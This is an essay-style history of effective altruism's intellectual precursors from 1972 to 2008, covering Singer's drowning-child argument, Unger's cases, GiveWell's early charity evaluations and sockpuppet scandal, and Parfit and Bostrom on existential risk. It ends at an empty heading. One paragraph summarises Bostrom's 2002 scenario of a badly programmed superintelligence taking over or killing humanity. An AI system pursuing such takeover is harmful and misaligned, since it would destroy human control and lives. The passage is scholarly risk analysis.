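# Intellectual precursors of effective altruism, 1972 to 2008

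## Do well-off people have a duty to save distant strangers?

Effective altruism is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good with given resources, and the movement of people who try to act on the answers. The movement took shape in Oxford in 2009, when the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to highly effective charities. The people around it settled on the name "effective altruism" in 2011.

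Between 1972 and 2008, before effective altruism had a name, philosophers argued over what rich people owe to poor ones, a few donors tried to work out what it costs to save a life, and others argued for putting humanity's survival first. Much of this history involves utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, counting everyone equally. A utilitarian has an obvious reason to help strangers abroad, since a pound does more for someone starving than for someone comfortable. Peter Singer, an Australian philosopher then in his twenties, took on the harder task of persuading everyone else. Giving What We Can, in its guide *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*, credits his essay with helping to inspire the modern effective giving movement. But the argument took decades to reach people outside philosophy, according to the John Templeton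 Foundation's *Moral Thought Experiments and the Shallow Pond*.

### Singer's argument

*Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972) starts from the refugee crisis in East Bengal, now Bangladesh. Poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had left at least nine million people destitute. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, but all donors together had given about £65 million. Britain, one of the more generous donors, had given £14.75 million, while its share of the unrecoverable development costs of the supersonic airliner Concorde already exceeded £275 million.

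The argument itself is short:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. By giving to famine relief, well-off people can prevent such suffering and death without a sacrifice of that kind.
4. So they ought to give, and they do wrong if they don't.

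The second premise is by far the most important philosophically, and Singer defines its key phrase carefully. A helper sacrifices something of comparable moral importance if she causes something comparably bad to happen, does something wrong in itself, or fails to promote a moral good comparable in significance to the harm she could prevent. Because this definition allows that some acts are wrong whatever their results, one need not be a utilitarian to accept the premise.

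Besides this strong version of the principle, Singer offers a moderate one, under which we ought to prevent something very bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. He illustrates the moderate version with a famous example. A man walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning. The man ought to wade in, because muddying his clothes hardly matters and the child's death would matter enormously.

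The strong version of Singer's principle requires people to give until they reach the level of marginal utility, the point where giving more would cause them or their dependants as much suffering as the gift relieved. Singer wrote that this would mean living in nearly the same material circumstances as a Bengali refugee, and he thought the strong version was correct. Under the moderate version, a giver might stop earlier, since one could hold that reducing a family to that level is itself significantly bad. She would still have to give up clothes she buys only to look well dressed, and many similar purchases. Singer expected that if people did this, the consumer society would slow down and perhaps disappear. He also saw a practical limit to giving, because a country that gave away 40 percent of its national product might shrink its economy so much that it gave less in total than it would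 at 25 percent.

Neither version takes into account how far away the victim is or how many other people could help. Singer argues that anyone who accepts impartiality cannot discount a person merely for being far away. He allows that people may once have been justified in looking after their own town first, because they knew better what their neighbours needed. He thought this justification no longer applied, since relief organisations now had expert staff on the spot. That is a claim about how well aid works, and his paper does not contain the kind of evidence needed to support it.

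If other people stand around the pond, equally close and doing nothing, a passer-by may feel less guilty about walking on, but Singer argues that he has no less reason to pull the child out. Singer also considers a subtler argument from numbers. If everyone in a donor's circumstances gave £5 to the Bengal Relief Fund, the refugees would have enough. She has no reason to give more than anyone else in those circumstances, so she has no obligation to give more than £5. Singer accepts both premises but rejects the inference, because the first premise concerns what would happen if everyone gave, while the conclusion concerns what she owes as things stand. The premises show only that she would owe no more than £5 if everyone gave £5. The gap between the £65 million given and the £464 million needed was equal to about eighty million such gifts, which others were not making, so a sixth pound from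 her would still prevent suffering.

This reply seems to lead to an absurdity. If everyone reasons this way and gives to the limit, the fund will collect more than the refugees can use, and everyone doing their duty will turn out worse than everyone doing a little less. Singer answers that this can happen only if people give at about the same time, without expecting others to give. What others have given, or will probably give, is part of a donor's circumstances and changes how much she ought to give. People may therefore give too much if they are reasonably mistaken about what others will give, but not if they all do what they really ought to do.

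Singer also asked where the money should go. One objection to famine relief was that it only postpones starvation while populations grow. Singer replied that this, if true, was a reason to fund population control, not to keep the money. In a later postscript he wrote more generally that aid should be "of whatever type is most effective", and he thought agricultural development was usually a better long-term investment than food. He also wrote that there was a serious case for refusing aid to countries that would not try to slow their population growth. But he offered no method for comparing different kinds of aid. The closest thing to a price in the paper is the Bengal estimate, which works out at roughly £50 to keep one refugee alive for a year.

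### Arthur and the demandingness objection

The philosopher John Arthur criticized the moderate principle. Singer had left readers to decide what counts as morally significant, and Arthur pointed out that someone might sincerely include dressing fashionably, in which case the principle implies little or no duty to give. In the postscript, Singer conceded that a person could hold such a view without obvious irrationality, so the moderate principle makes the duty too easy to escape. But he thought most people would admit that they spend considerable sums on things that have no moral significance by their own standards, and for them the principle still implies a substantial duty.

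Arthur also held that we may give our own interests extra weight simply because they are ours. Singer replied that moral judgement by definition involves some impartiality. A rule that each person looks after her own life first may help a society run well, but he thought it no longer holds when people are starving to death.

The concession on moral significance weakens Singer's argument more than he acknowledges. He had introduced the moderate principle as "surely undeniable", to persuade readers who would not accept the strong one. If the moderate principle is too weak, his case depends on the strong principle, which requires people to give until they are nearly as poor as those they help.

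Singer's argument faces the demandingness objection, which holds that a moral theory must be wrong if it requires very large personal sacrifices. Singer accepts that his view requires them. He says that, given the state of the world, we ought to work full time to relieve great suffering, with allowances only for things like exhaustion that would make us less effective. He sees no reason why this should count against his position rather than against our ordinary standards of behaviour. Most people are self-interested to some degree and will fall short of this duty, but that is no evidence that the duty does not exist.

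Singer gives more attention to a practical form of the worry, which he finds in the earlier philosophers Henry Sidgwick and J. O. Urmson. If a moral code asks too much, ordinary people may abandon all of it, including the ban on murder. Singer thinks this unlikely. A proposal to give away half will sound absurd where a rich man who gives 5 percent of his income is considered very generous. But what people can bring themselves to do depends a good deal on what those around them do and expect. The worry also concerns only what we should demand of others, so it doesn't help a person decide what she herself ought to do.

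Whether any of this answers the objection depends on what one accepts as evidence. Singer starts from the principle and concludes that people should change how they live. His critic finds that conclusion incredible and infers that the principle is faulty. The pond example cannot settle the matter, because a person may be quite certain that she must save the drowning child and just as certain that she may keep her money.

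### Unger's two cases

Peter Unger, a philosopher at New York University, got to know Singer there in the early 1970s, discussed the paper with him and was convinced by its main ideas. But in *Living High and Letting Die*, Unger (1996) still called the argument "inconclusive" because of a case he named the Envelope. UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund, writes to ask for $100. The recipient correctly believes that unless he sends it, over thirty more children will soon die (Unger assumed a rough cost of $3 per life). He throws the letter away, and the children die. Almost everyone condemns the man who walks past the pond but thinks the man with the letter did nothing wrong. Readers who trust their reaction to the Envelope will reject Singer's principle.

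Unger distinguishes two ways of treating such reactions. Preservationists take nearly all our responses to particular cases as good evidence of our basic moral values, and look for principles that fit those responses. He places the moral philosophers Frances Kamm and Judith Jarvis Thomson close to this position. His own view, Liberationism, is that many of these responses come from psychological distortion and do not reflect our basic moral values.

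To decide between the two, he replaces the pond with a much costlier rescue. In the Vintage Sedan, a driver whose one luxury is a restored Mercedes stops at a country crossroads and finds a man bleeding from the leg, which he cut on barbed wire while trespassing to watch birds. The man's life is in no immediate danger, but he will lose the leg unless the driver takes him to a hospital fifty miles away, and the blood would do over $5,000 of damage to the leather seats. The driver leaves him there, and the man loses his leg.

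People judge the driver harshly, yet the Envelope looks worse on almost every count that plainly matters. Helping would have cost less than a fiftieth as much. More than thirty small children died, whereas the one trespasser lost a leg. The children also had no part in causing their trouble, unlike the trespasser, who had largely brought his on himself.

If the lenient verdict on the Envelope is right, some other difference between the cases has to justify it. Unger tests each candidate with new cases. The obvious candidate is physical distance. In the Bungalow Compound, the needy children live in Haiti just outside a holiday resort, some a few feet beyond the wall, and people still excuse the holidaymaker who ignores UNICEF's letter. In the CB Radios, the wounded man radios for help from ten miles away, and people still condemn the driver who heads in another direction.

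Next he considers the number of possible rescuers. Three other drivers, all richer and nearer, hear the radio call and refuse to get involved. People still condemn the fourth driver, much as Singer said they should.

A subtler suggestion is that the Sedan involves an emergency, while the Envelope involves ongoing misery. To test this, Unger imagines a UNICEF letter about Haitian children who were doing well by local standards until a hurricane put them in mortal danger. People excuse throwing that letter away too. He also finds it preposterous that children who have been badly off all their lives should have a weaker claim to help than a man who was fine until recently.

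On his account, the verdicts vary with how conspicuous the need is to the person who could meet it, but conspicuousness has no moral weight of its own. Someone who must choose between saving ninety-nine strangers in plain view and a hundred out of sight should save the hundred.

The evidence about what people think is thin. Unger asked students, colleagues and friends "informally and intermittently", and when a research psychologist offered the cases to graduate students as a dissertation project, none took it up. Unger also acknowledges a logical gap. Even if the two verdicts must agree, one could excuse the driver instead of condemning the man with the letter. Unger calls that option "repellently implausible", and most readers will agree, but he is relying on a reaction to a case after spending many pages teaching readers to distrust such reactions. He argues that people have little chance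 to overlook what they already value when a need is conspicuous, so their response to the Sedan can be trusted.

The same method leads to conclusions well beyond famine relief. According to Kamm's (1999) review of *Living High and Letting Die*, Unger wants to prove that we must in general accept great losses of property to prevent suffering and death, may impose such losses on others, may kill some people to prevent more deaths, and must even kill ourselves for that end. Philosophers usually resist such claims by appealing to intuitions about cases, which Unger has tried to discredit. Singer welcomed this attack on intuitions, and in *On the Appeal to Intuitions in Ethics* he called the book the most serious challenge yet to the view that we must test moral theories against them. A reader who finds the claims about killing intolerable may instead take them as a reason to doubt the method.

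Unger formulates a principle on which a person must help to reduce early deaths only if she would remain reasonably well off, and very nearly as well off as she ever was. Under this principle, the man who throws the letter away acts wrongly, but no one could ever be required to give up much. One can therefore reject the lenient verdict on the Envelope without accepting a ruinous morality. Unger himself goes on to argue that a well-off person must give away most of what she has and most of what she will receive for the foreseeable future.

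In his last chapter, Unger seems to take back a good deal of this. He proposes that moral words such as "wrong" and "all right" behave like "flat". People can truly call a croquet lawn flat in a conversation where small bumps don't matter. Similarly, the context of a moral judgement determines which considerations count and how close to ideal a person's conduct must come. He concludes that it is correct to call throwing the letter away wrong in the demanding context he has set up, and correct to call it acceptable in everyday contexts.

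Fred Feldman (1998), in a critical study also titled *Living High and Letting Die*, thought that this undermined the book's central point. He argued that if people who throw the letter away and think it permissible are making no mistake, Unger has given them nothing to correct. "Even the stingiest tightwad" can agree that he would owe more under very strict standards. Unger's answer is that someone who keeps to lenient contexts reinforces a barrier to moral progress, and that the severe judgements accord better with morality in the most important senses. In a 1995 paper he had also written that a person who cares strongly about being ethical will take care to set demanding contexts for herself more often. Feldman was not satisfied, because "important", "immoral" and "ethical" are evaluative words too, and on Unger's theory they are true only relative to some context. Unger insisted to him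 in correspondence that the first six chapters did more than illustrate a theory about language.

Feldman seems right about the last chapter. Without a standard for ranking contexts, Unger cannot say that a comfortable person who stays in the lenient context is mistaken. But the comparison between the Sedan and the Envelope does not depend on the theory of meaning. Feldman believed, for other reasons, that most of us ought to give far more than we do.

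### The political objection

Martha Nussbaum, who reviewed Unger's book for the London Review of Books in 1997, found his diagnosis of our irrationality about distant people "ingenious and cogent", but attacked what he told people to do about it. She argued that if all well-off people gave most of their property to Oxfam and UNICEF, universities and religious charities would go short, governments would fall into disarray, and unelected officials would control a large fraction of the world's wealth. The economist Amartya Sen had shown that free speech and a free press play a big part in averting famine, so famine might well return in a world run by aid agencies.

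Unger protested in the letters page of the London Review of Books that he had addressed an individual reader in the world as it is, where most affluent people give next to nothing and will go on doing so. Singer also wrote in, comparing Nussbaum's reasoning to the claim that it is wrong to work late to avoid the rush hour because, if everyone did, the rush hour would come later. As in his answer to the £5 argument, his point was that what would happen if everyone gave does not settle what one person should do when hardly anyone does. Nussbaum maintained that it was irresponsible to make a practical recommendation that would be disastrous if people followed it.

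Unger and Singer have the better of that exchange. Nussbaum had a stronger point when she asked which strategies do most for the poor. She listed several alternatives to direct relief, including research, politics and development economics. She also complained that Unger slighted the practical value of thought when he suggested that academics become corporate lawyers so that they could give more away. The pond case doesn't rule out her alternatives. Singer had written in 1972 that he would sympathise with someone who thought campaigning more important than giving, and his principle is that people should prevent suffering, without specifying how. This version of the political objection is therefore compatible with the duty and concerns the factual question of how to fulfil it.

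The argument continues. In 2025, David Edmonds, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Death in a Shallow Pond*, a history of the thought experiment. In an interview for Philosophy News' *Recently Published Book Spotlight*, he says the book also examines whether failing to donate really is like letting the child drown. He treats demandingness partly as a psychological problem. According to a review in BJGP Life, he thinks the thought experiment requires more than almost all of us are prepared to give.

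Dylan Neri's hostile review, *Death in a Shallow Pond by David Edmonds* (2026), criticizes Edmonds for never asking why so many children are drowning and for leaving out capitalism. Neri asks which charity the abolitionists should have donated to. The question counts against anyone who believes that donations can solve everything. It is a weaker objection to Singer, under whose principle people should have given money to an abolitionist society, or volunteered at its meetings, if that was the way to prevent the most suffering.

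## What does it cost to save a life, and how could a donor find out?

People who accept Singer's principle still need an estimate of cost-effectiveness, the good achieved per unit of money, which can be expressed as dollars per death prevented. Unger gave two such estimates in *Living High and Letting Die*, and they differ by a factor of more than sixty.

At the start of the book, Unger estimates the cost of saving a child's life. A packet of oral rehydration salts costs about 15 cents and can keep a child with severe diarrhoea from dying. He multiplies that price by twenty to cover overheads, transport, repeat treatments and the children who soon die of something else. The result, $3, is a guess, and he warns that it may be too low. In the summer of 1995 he telephoned experts at UNICEF, the Rockefeller Foundation, Johns Hopkins University and the World Bank to get a better figure.

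Unger reaches that figure in his sixth chapter by asking what it would cost to give a sick two-year-old in a country such as Pakistan or Nigeria a better than 90 percent chance of reaching twenty-one. Children who reach five in fair health already have that chance, so he counts the cost of care until then and adds a year to be safe. His main source was José-Luis Bobadilla, a senior health specialist at the World Bank.

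| Step | Cost per child | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One year of care | $13 | Bobadilla's figure of just over $12, rounded up |
| Add 20 percent for associated costs | $16 | Experts' figure, rounded up |
| Pay for four years | $64 | Three years, plus one for caution |
| Double it | $128 | Supposition that half the money goes to children under two |
| Add the American UNICEF committee's costs | $188 | No breakdown given |
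| Round up | $200 | Caution |

The experts' figures end at the second row. The doubling is Unger's own assumption, and the step from $128 to $188 implies that nearly a third of each donation covers expenses in the United States. He then lowers his estimate again, to forty children saved for every $10,000, or $250 each.

In Unger's Envelope case, a man throws away a letter from UNICEF. A $100 donation would save over thirty children if saving each one cost $3, but it would not save even one if the cost were $250. Unger says this difference doesn't matter morally, because a well-off person ought to give even if saving one child costs many thousands of dollars. But a donor choosing between charities needs to know the actual cost.

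The sum also has a gap that more telephone calls would not have closed. Unger works out the price of looking after one child, which equals the price of saving one life only if every child he pays for would otherwise have died. In general:

cost per death prevented = cost per child ÷ (chance of survival with care − chance of survival without it)

Unger wants the child in his example to be in as much danger as the one in Singer's pond. But a clinic treats whoever comes in, including many children who would have recovered anyway. To use invented figures, if care costs $200 per child and raises the chance of survival from 70 to 90 percent, saving one life costs $1,000.

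### What health economists already knew

Health economists had recently acquired a common unit for such comparisons, the disability-adjusted life year or DALY, which is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. To count the DALYs a disease causes, they add the years people lose by dying early to the years they spend ill, multiplying each year of illness by a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death). Suppose a programme costs $30,000, prevents the death of someone with forty years left to live, and spares others twenty years of an illness weighted at 0.5. It averts fifty DALYs, at $600 each. The unit lets an economist compare a vaccine that prevents deaths with a treatment that prevents blindness, though someone has to choose the weights.

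The World Bank used DALYs in its *World Development Report 1993* to compare what different health measures achieve for the money. The Disease Control Priorities project, which the Bank also backed, published a much longer review the same year and a second edition in 2006. The first edition's editors included Bobadilla and W. Henry Mosley of Johns Hopkins, who had given Unger Bobadilla's number. Unger had therefore reached the right people, but he only skimmed the World Bank's report, to check what UNICEF wrote about the causes of childhood deaths.

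Donors made little use of this work. In July 2007 Holden Karnofsky, then starting a charity evaluator, wrote in GiveWell's *Go time* that he was shocked at how hard it was to find discussions of the most effective way to fight malaria. The Disease Control Priorities project had published a chapter on malaria the year before. His business plan cites the project's website, but as a source for the number of children who die of diarrhoea. In any case, the economists compared treatments rather than charities, so a donor who learned from them that bed nets were good value still did not know which charity got nets to people who used them.

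### Eight friends and two questions

GiveWell began in 2006 as a part-time project of eight friends who worked in finance and wanted to do as much good as possible with their donations. Its 2007 business plan, *The Case for the Clear Fund*, describes how each of them picked a problem, such as malaria or microfinance, and asked charities working on it what they did with donors' money and what evidence they had that it helped people.

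A later version of *The Case for the Clear Fund* reproduces some of the answers. When asked for a detailed budget, Save the Children replied that on average 91 percent of its spending went to programmes. When asked for evidence of results, Boys and Girls Harbor sent a link to its four-star rating on the website Charity Navigator. International Medical Corps found the inquiry refreshing but needed time to search its files. The president of Smile Train accused Karnofsky of running a scam and wrote to the president of the firm where he worked. The Robin Hood Foundation, which had a reputation for rigorous evaluation, eventually told the group that information on its grantees' effectiveness was confidential. Karnofsky needed eighteen months and $11,000 of his own donations to understand what the Children's Aid Society did.

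GiveWell selected these exchanges to show that it was needed, and a charity may do excellent work without having time to answer a stranger's questions. Still, a donor could not use replies like these to compare charities' results.

Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, another of the eight, left their jobs in 2007 to do the work full time. They raised $300,000 from former coworkers, according to GiveWell's *Our Story* (2018). They used some of the money to set up a grant-making fund, the Clear Fund.

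### The case against overhead ratios

Charity Navigator rated over 5,000 charities using only their tax returns, and gave higher scores to those that spent little on administration and fundraising. To show what such a rating misses, GiveWell examined AmeriCares, a large medical aid charity that had four stars and reported over 97 percent of its spending as grants and direct assistance. AmeriCares had filed 55 pages of attachments, more than the law required, listing its grantees and shipments. But it described its direct assistance only as "Medical, dental, and hospital expenses provided". A donor could not tell from this how many people AmeriCares had helped, or how much.

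GiveWell accepted that overhead ratios might expose a charity that exists mainly to pay salaries. But the ratios cannot separate competent charities from well-meaning incompetent ones, and overhead pays for useful things, including talented staff and studies of whether programmes work. GiveWell's *Which of these boasts is not like the others?* compares charities that advertise low overheads to a carmaker boasting that it spends hardly anything on design. But GiveWell's *Straw man?* cites a survey in which 75 percent of wealthy households said they would give more if charities spent less on administration.

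Erich Riesenberg, a donor who often argued with Karnofsky online, pointed out that GiveWell's favourites had low overheads too. In the comments on GiveWell's *Tough calls*, Karnofsky replied that large charities tend to score well on overhead ratios whatever their quality. He added that charities kept telling GiveWell they did little self-evaluation because they wanted to keep overheads low. If so, donors who insist on low overheads are discouraging the research they need to find out what their money does.

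Trent Stamp, Charity Navigator's president, told Alliance magazine he wasn't sure why GiveWell needed to tear down others who were trying to help donors. Yet in December 2009 Charity Navigator joined GiveWell and others in a press release on the overhead ratio. *Efficient Charity*, an online essay, quotes the release to argue that the ratio is a bad measure.

### One grant per cause

GiveWell's founders thought charities would answer questions more readily if they could win a substantial grant. They first planned seven causes and then settled on five. Two were saving lives in Africa and helping people there to support themselves. The other three were early childhood, schooling and employment in New York City. The best charity in each cause would get $25,000. GiveWell invited 247 charities, and 134 applied, according to its *2007 Progress Report*. In the first round, each applicant submitted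 its best-documented programme, and GiveWell planned to investigate about ten finalists per cause. It promised to publish all its reasoning and, unless a charity asked otherwise, all the material it had used.

The plan also set out an ideal measure for each cause. For fighting disease, this was the number of people alive and functioning who would have been killed or debilitated without the charity, per dollar per year. This measure includes the comparison missing from Unger's calculation. GiveWell expected to fall well short of it, since charities had little data on the people they served and hardly ever had a control group. Dividing a charity's budget by the lives it saves can also give a misleading estimate of what extra donations would achieve. The result can overstate the cost of saving one more life if the offices and staff are already in place, or understate it if, for instance, a programme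 has already hired all the available local doctors and more money will not produce any.

GiveWell compared charities only when their goals were directly comparable. A malaria charity and a tuberculosis charity both try to prevent deaths, so the one that prevents more deaths per dollar is the better choice. Saving lives and creating jobs are different goals, and GiveWell thought that converting them to a common unit would hide a philosophical decision. Instead, it would find charities for whichever goal a donor chose. The founders also declined to weigh small benefits to many people against large benefits to a few, a comparison economists can make using the DALY.

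GiveWell's approach fell short of cause neutrality, which means choosing a problem to work on by how much good can be done rather than by prior attachment. A New Yorker who cared about local schools could learn which school charity to support, but GiveWell would not advise her to support a health charity in Africa instead. In its first year, GiveWell also left out research, political advocacy and environmental protection, partly because they are hard to evaluate, though such causes could still be the best use of money.

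By December 2007, Hassenfeld was already unhappy that GiveWell had to give a grant in every cause, as he wrote in its *When apples are better than oranges*. The employment charities GiveWell recommended spent $10,000 to $50,000 to make one New Yorker self-supporting, and he expected $50,000 to save at least fifty lives in Africa. He still thought the choice between causes was often a matter of personal taste, but he hoped that seeing the costs would change people's minds. GiveWell's later *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* discusses how a donor should choose between cash for poor households, treatment for clubfoot and medicine to prevent malaria.

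### The first grants and the first prices

GiveWell's board chose its first three winners on December 17, 2007. The grant for saving lives went to Population Services International (PSI), which sells bed nets, condoms and water purification kits in poor countries at below-market prices. The board chose PSI by three votes to two over Partners in Health, which runs hospitals and health centres with local staff. Karnofsky admitted in *Tough calls* that three outsiders had outvoted the two members with more experience in the field.

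GiveWell's *Developing World*, the overview of its first-year research, estimated that PSI saved a life for $250 with its diarrhoea programmes and for $750 with bed nets, and prevented an HIV infection for $700. Partners in Health might be saving a life for about $3,500. The vote between the two charities was close despite these figures, because supporters of Partners in Health valued care that meets a community's needs as a whole.

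The other two winners were Opportunity International, a microfinance organisation, and the HOPE Program, which trains unemployed New Yorkers. In both cases Karnofsky and Hassenfeld had initially preferred another charity. Karnofsky wrote that "everyone in the room was completely guessing" about whether to teach job-seekers advanced or basic skills.

GiveWell's estimates of the cost of saving a life rose as its research went on. In December 2006, Karnofsky based an estimate on the GiveWell blog on a study that found insecticide-treated nets save about six lives a year for every thousand children protected. Nets cost $10, cover two children each and last about four years, so $5,000 would protect a thousand children and save 24 lives over that time, at roughly $200 a life. Unlike Unger, Karnofsky counted only deaths that the nets prevented. But he assumed that families would use the nets as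 they had in the study, and GiveWell later found that use varied widely from place to place. By late 2007, GiveWell's *Cheap ways to save lives* called nets "a little overrated", and the founders were quoting about $1,000 a life for a good charity in Africa. GiveWell's full report on PSI estimated that preventing a death from malaria cost $500 to $2,500.

The founders also worried about what "a life saved" meant. A five-year-old saved from malaria by a net may have a weak immune system and die of something else. GiveWell also did not know how many of those who survived to sixty would be healthy.

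The estimates have kept rising. A forum post from 2025 or later, *Can Bill Gates Save A Life for Under $2,000?*, put GiveWell's current estimate for its top four charities at $3,500 to $5,500 per life saved. General inflation since 2007 explains only a small part of the increase.

### Did the method reward paperwork?

Greg Simon, president of the medical research group FasterCures, objected to GiveWell's whole approach in *GiveWell's Not Getting It Well* (2007), complaining that it measured who could send in documents fastest and neglected research. Riesenberg made a similar complaint in the comments on a GiveWell (2008) board statement, saying that GiveWell had mainly weeded out charities that would not hand over their data. He thought its one finding, that saving a life in Africa costs less than employment assistance in New York, was common sense.

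GiveWell answered that the alternative was worse, because donors who assume that their money does good will never find out if they are wrong. It argued that a charity that can demonstrate results, such as lives saved, is very different from one that offers only a fundraiser's report of a gut feeling.

The critics were right about what the first grants showed. PSI was the best choice among charities that had applied and documented their work, but a better one may have been missing from the pool. Karnofsky had written in *Go time* that the first round would pick out charities that could show their work did some good, and that finding which did the most could wait. He later said that most organisations with a lower cost per life than Partners in Health had told him so little that he could not tell what 80 to 90 percent of their work was. GiveWell also acknowledged that vaccination and programmes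 against neglected tropical diseases might be significantly more cost-effective than its strongest applicants.

Still, GiveWell's reply is partly convincing, since a donor cannot act on results that nobody will show her. PSI also gave some reason to trust its numbers. After GiveWell published its draft reviews, PSI sent in lower estimates of the HIV infections it had prevented, becoming the first charity to correct its figures downwards. Karnofsky announced on the GiveWell blog that he was giving PSI a prize of $500 from his own money.

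### The covert promotion

The founders secretly advertised GiveWell online in the same month as the first grants. Karnofsky, using the name "geremiah", asked on the web forum Ask MetaFilter where to donate. He answered as "Holden0" with a link to GiveWell, then returned as "geremiah" to praise GiveWell and mark the answer as the best. He also emailed ten bloggers in a colleague's name, posing as an admirer with no connection to GiveWell. Hassenfeld posted one comment as "Talia", and both men recommended GiveWell on other sites without making clear that they worked there. GiveWell later published a full list of what they had done.

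MetaFilter's users exposed the scheme. Karnofsky apologised on the GiveWell (2007) blog for "a horrible lapse in judgment" and said he had been short of sleep. The board called the deception indefensible. It removed him as executive director from January 3, 2008, but kept him on as a program officer, and it fined both founders. According to the GiveWell board's statement, staff and directors would have to disclose their affiliation when communicating with others, and anyone who had donated since December 1 could get a refund.

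Several commenters thought this was too lenient for an organisation that demanded openness from everyone else, and complained that the board would not disclose the size of Karnofsky's fine. The board did post a recording of the meeting where it disciplined him. It met again on March 4, 2008 to decide the grants it had postponed for two New York causes, early childhood and schooling. GiveWell's reputation took longer to recover. In July, the blog Createquity (2008) reported that the MetaFilter thread was still the fourth Google result for "GiveWell", and that its author had just met someone at a party who remembered GiveWell as a hoax.

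## Should preventing human extinction come before helping people alive now?

GiveWell counted the deaths a charity prevented among people already living. More than twenty years earlier Derek Parfit, a philosopher at Oxford, had argued that the worst thing about some disasters is the loss of everyone who would have lived later. Parfit (1984), on the closing pages of *Reasons and Persons*, compares three outcomes:

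1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the war that leaves survivors, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If the survivors rebuild, nearly all of civilised history still lies ahead of them, and a war that kills everyone destroys that future. If that whole possible history lasted a day, everything up to now would take a fraction of a second.

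Parfit thought two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would count the happiness that extinction would prevent. Others see little value in a mere sum of happiness but care about science, art and progress towards a just world. They would mourn the loss of the highest achievements in these areas, which Parfit expected to come in future centuries.

Parfit's comparison depends on the survivors recovering. *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2025) accepts his ethics but questions this assumption. Suppose a war kills half the population and destroys half the factories, farms and houses. Each survivor then has as much capital as before, so wages stay the same, and on standard economic models people have as many children as they would have had anyway. The population may grow again, but it remains half of what it would have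 been. If the same held after a war that killed 99 percent, Parfit's ranking would be wrong even for someone who counts every future generation, because the war with survivors would already have prevented 99 percent of all future lives.

The population does recover in the Malthusian model, where it grows until it reaches the limit set by natural resources. Economists broadly consider that model irrelevant to modern fertility, which has fallen as incomes have risen. But Parfit needs the model to hold only at some point in a billion years. Groups that keep having large families will eventually make up most of the population, and Alexandrie and Eden acknowledge that this selection could bring Malthusian conditions back. Parfit's ranking is probably right over that length of time, though it depends on a guess about demography that he did not discuss.

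### Existential risk

In *Existential Risks*, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) named this kind of danger "existential risk" and defined it as one that threatens to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition includes some disasters that humanity would survive, such as a world government that halted technological progress for good. It excludes a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years, because humanity could recover from it. Parfit's war with survivors would also be an existential disaster if the population never grew back, so Alexandrie and Eden's objection is weaker against Bostrom than against Parfit.

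Bostrom thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 percent, though he called this a subjective opinion and gave no calculation for it. He proposed a rule of thumb, "Maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster. He also worried that moral effort goes to "feel-good projects" instead, and complained that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about existential risks. He thanks Singer, among others, for discussions, so by 2002 proponents of the arguments about distant strangers and about extinction had at least talked to each other.

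The paper treats artificial intelligence as one danger among many. In a rough ranking of ways humanity might suddenly die out, Bostrom puts "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. A superintelligence is a machine far cleverer than people, and its makers might give it the wrong goals. If told to solve a mathematical problem, it might turn the solar system into a giant calculator and kill the person who asked. It might also take over without killing everyone, as might a human mind uploaded to a computer, or a small group that controlled the first superintelligence. In an appendix, Bostrom adds that machine minds could copy themselves so quickly that competition might eliminate the activities we value, and that a friendly superintelligence is one thing that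 might prevent this. He still wanted superintelligence to arrive early, and before advanced nanotechnology, because he thought it would reduce other risks and that we would have to face its own dangers at some point anyway.

### The arithmetic of astronomical waste

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) begins with the cost of delay. Stars are burning, and nobody is using their energy. A civilisation that had spread through our supercluster of galaxies could use it to support people, including minds running on computers. Bostrom estimates how many:

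10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per second per star ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per second per brain = 10³⁸ minds at a time

If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means roughly 10³⁸ fewer lives. Bostrom also gives a biological estimate, which doesn't assume that computers can host minds. With ten billion people around each star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and a one-second delay would still mean over 10¹³ fewer lives. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term (Pablo 2023), "astronomical waste" strictly means this loss from delay, though many writers use it for the loss from extinction.

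These figures seem to tell a utilitarian to speed up technology at any price. Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, because the future also has to happen. He reasons with expected value, the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed. Suppose the future would last T years, each equally valuable, and humanity has a probability p of reaching it. The expected value is p × T. Now suppose that a delay of D years would raise the probability by an amount d. The delay is worth accepting if

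(p + d) × (T − D) > p × T, which means D < T × d ÷ (p + d)

Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the longest acceptable delay is at least T × d, where T is how long the future lasts and d is the reduction in risk. If the future lasts a billion years, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. Galaxies last for several billion years. People can realistically speed up or slow down technology only by years or decades, and a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by one in a hundred million. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should simply minimise existential risk.

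Later cosmology supports him. Alexandrie and Eden cite Toby Ord's estimate that each year of delay puts about one five-billionth of the reachable universe permanently out of reach, because space is expanding. On that estimate, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 50 million years. In a 2025 chapter in the same volume as theirs, Ord identifies an exception, which is that reaching every stage of history a little sooner can compete with preventing extinction if value keeps rising exponentially until the end, which he thinks unlikely.

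The 2003 paper contains less about AI than the 2002 one. Bostrom assumes that computers could run human minds and mentions that a technological "singularity" might arrive within the lifetime of people then living, but he does not discuss AI as a threat.

### What the argument assumes

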